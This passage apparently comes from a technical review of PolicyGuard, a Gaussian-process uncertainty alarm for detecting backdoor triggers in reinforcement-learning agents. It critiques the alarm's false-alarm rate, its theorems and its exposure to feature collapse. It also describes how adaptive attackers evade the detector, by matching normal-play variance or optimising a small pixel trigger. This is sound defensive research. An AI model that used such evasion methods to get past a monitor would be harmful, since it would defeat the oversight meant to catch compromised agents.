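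An AUROC of about 0.86 can still mean many false alarms. Against a newer attack on Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75.3% of triggered steps and flagged 10.1% of normal ones. At that rate, a 200-step game without any trigger would set off about 20 alarms. Guo and Huang mention safe default actions as a possible response to alarms but leave this to future work. An agent that switched to a default action 20 times per game might lose even when it isn't attacked.

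The alarm was also tested against attackers who knew about it. In two of the games with opponents, the attacker chose bad actions whose variance matched that of normal play. The backdoor worked only when more than 40% of the training data carried it, and by then the agent played worse without the trigger and the variance rose well above normal. In Breakout, the attacker optimised the pixel trigger to keep the variance low, but a refitted model still reached an AUROC of 0.837.

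### What the theorems guarantee

Guo and Huang support the alarm with a theorem that limits the variance near familiar steps. Let $n$ be the number of recorded steps within distance $\rho$ of $x$, let $L$ limit how quickly the kernel can change, and let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance. With $k(x,x) = 1$, the theorem states

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) \;\le\; \frac{n\,(4L\rho - L^2\rho^2) + \sigma^2}{n\,(1 + 2L\rho) + \sigma^2}$$

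When $L = 1$, $\rho = 0.01$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the variance at a step with 1,000 recorded steps nearby is at most 0.039. With none nearby, it is at most 1, the same limit as before training. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect few alarms on familiar steps, but it does not show that unfamiliar steps will raise alarms, because it allows their variance to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Showing that would require a lower limit on the variance at unfamiliar steps.

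The theorem also assumes a noisy measurement of the function at every recorded step. EDGE's training data contain only one return per episode, so even the guarantee for familiar steps doesn't directly apply.

According to a second theorem, triggered steps have a higher expected variance than normal ones. The proof assumes that the embeddings of triggered steps lie farther from the inducing points, but whether they do is most of what a user of the alarm would want to know. Even with this assumption, the proof has a gap, because lower covariances with all the inducing points do not always mean a higher variance when those points are correlated.

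For example, suppose there are two inducing points at $(0, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0)$, with a length-scale of 1 and exactly known values. A normal step at $(0.25, 1)$ is 1.03 from both points and has a variance of 0.63. A triggered step at $(-1.1, 0)$ is farther from both, at 1.1 and 1.6, but has a variance of only 0.51. Its variance is lower because it lies on the line through the two points, and the difference between their known values shows how the function changes along that line.

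### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar embeddings

The assumption about distance can fail because a neural network produces the embeddings. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes how an unconstrained deep kernel can map unfamiliar inputs to the same embeddings as familiar ones, so the Gaussian process assigns low uncertainty to both. In the example with one inducing point, a triggered frame that the network maps exactly to that point gets a score of 0.10, the lowest possible.

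The paper argues that the training objective encourages this feature collapse. The marginal likelihood includes a complexity penalty that falls when the inputs' values are more strongly correlated. A network can therefore lower the penalty by pushing inputs together, as long as it can still predict the returns. The objective doesn't reward keeping a distinction that doesn't help with prediction. A trigger of 3 by 3 pixels covers nine of the 7,056 pixels in PolicyGuard's Atari frames, in a corner that may never have mattered in the clean recordings.

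The usual remedy is to limit how much the network can distort distances. A bi-Lipschitz constraint requires constants $c$ and $C$ such that

$$c\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert \;\le\; C\,\lVert x - x' \rVert, \qquad c > 0$$

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart. Without it, the network could map every input to a single point. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a constraint in a deep kernel for states and actions, and *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) combines a Lipschitz constraint with a residual network, whose layers add their input to their output. The architecture that Guo and Huang list for PolicyGuard includes no such constraint. Adding one might not be enough for tiny triggers, because two frames that differ in nine pixels are already close together before the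 network processes them.

*Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) suggests, more speculatively, that a training objective that depends directly on the uncertainty about the function may penalise the overconfidence that comes with collapse. Including observation noise in the objective could hide this overconfidence, because a large noise term keeps the total variance reasonable even when the function's own variance has collapsed. EDGE's regression model includes such a noise term, and PolicyGuard's alarm uses the function's own variance.

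Complete collapse evidently didn't happen in PolicyGuard's experiments, since an AUROC of about 0.86 would then be impossible. In Guo and Huang's two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, the triggered steps also form separate groups. They suggest that this is partly because the model takes actions as well as states as input. Even if the network doesn't detect the patch of pixels, the agent's bad moves soon lead to states that don't occur in normal play. Such an alarm responds to the backdoor's effects, so it may come a few steps late. Guo and Huang observed that their agents needed at least seven consecutive bad steps to fail in the Atari games and ten in the MuJoCo games, which leaves some time to react.
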